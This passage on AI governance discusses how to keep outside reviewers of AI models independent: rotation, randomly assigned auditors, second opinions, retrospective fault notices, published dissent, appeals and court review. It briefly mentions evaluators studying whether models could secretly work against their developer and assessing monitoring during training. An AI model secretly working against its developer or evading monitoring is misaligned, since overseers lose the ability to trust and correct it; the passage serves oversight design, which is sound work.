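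Officials can test how much they depend on the reviewer by trying to repeat one of its main results. If they have to ask the reviewer how, they cannot check its work. They can also ask who would take over if the reviewer closed next month. It is a bad sign if no replacement could start before the next major release.

How a developer answers criticism also helps show whether it relies too heavily on the reviewer. A developer using the review properly answers a specific objection with the evidence. It is substituting approval for evidence if it replies only that the reviewer approved the model.

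Faults in the review that come to light by accident should also worry people. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection until an unrelated attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to look. A random check would probably have missed it, because only six of the 141,006 runs were bad and someone who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one.

### Rotation, second opinions and appeals

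Rotation limits how long a reviewer can depend on one client and brings in people who may notice what their predecessors missed. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit must step aside after five years. The European Union usually requires a listed company to change its audit firm after ten years. AI review would need shorter terms, since a model can become obsolete within a year, but replacing everyone at once would lose scarce knowledge. Replacing a third of the reviewers each year would be a reasonable compromise.

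Who appoints the reviewer may matter more than how long the reviewer serves. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where each plant normally chose and paid its auditor. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment did alone. There are also far fewer qualified reviewers of AI than pollution auditors, but even random assignment among three qualified teams would make it harder for a developer to pick a friendly one.

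A second opinion is most useful when the reviewer forms it before reading the first one and uses different tests. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developer, METR will assess alignment and monitoring during training, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models as they train.

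The four evaluators use different methods, which should make them less likely to share the same errors. But they mostly do different jobs, so on some questions OpenAI will have only one outside opinion. All four depend on OpenAI for access, and if it gave them the same incomplete records, they could all miss the same fault. OpenAI could reduce this risk by asking two of them to answer the same important question separately.

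Reviewers also need to find out when an earlier test was faulty. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that an evaluator be able to tell a client months later whether its tests ran on a faulty configuration. This would work like a product recall. For example, if reviewers had been notified when Irregular found the open connection, any who had relied on an affected result could have reopened the decision.

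Publishing dissent takes little effort and makes a review body less dependent on the majority of its members. Suppose three of a body's five specialists approve a model and two think its cyber tests were too easy. If the body publishes only its approval, readers will assume the specialists agreed. Another team can repeat the tests if the body also publishes the two objections, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Anthropic lets its outside reviewers publish disagreements, but it has made no similar promise about the trustees.

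An appeal allows a different group to reconsider a decision, but it can do harm if only the developer may appeal. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of faulty models, and an appeal panel wrongly overturns 20% of its correct rejections. Faulty models would then pass 36% of the time instead of 20%, the same rate as if the developer could go to two independent reviewers of that accuracy and needed approval from only one. Someone else, such as a dissenting reviewer, a safety officer at the company or the attorney general, must therefore be able to appeal against an approval.

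Court should be the last step, and it can leave the technical question to others. If a statute or an agreement with the state requires independent review, a judge can ask whether the reviewers had a financial interest, received all the developer's evidence and answered the main objections. American courts often review government agencies' decisions this way, sending badly reasoned ones back rather than replacing them. With a single review body, however, the case would go back to the people who made the mistake. The judge would need the power to send it to a different team, and to stop the developer from publishing the model's weights until that team finished.
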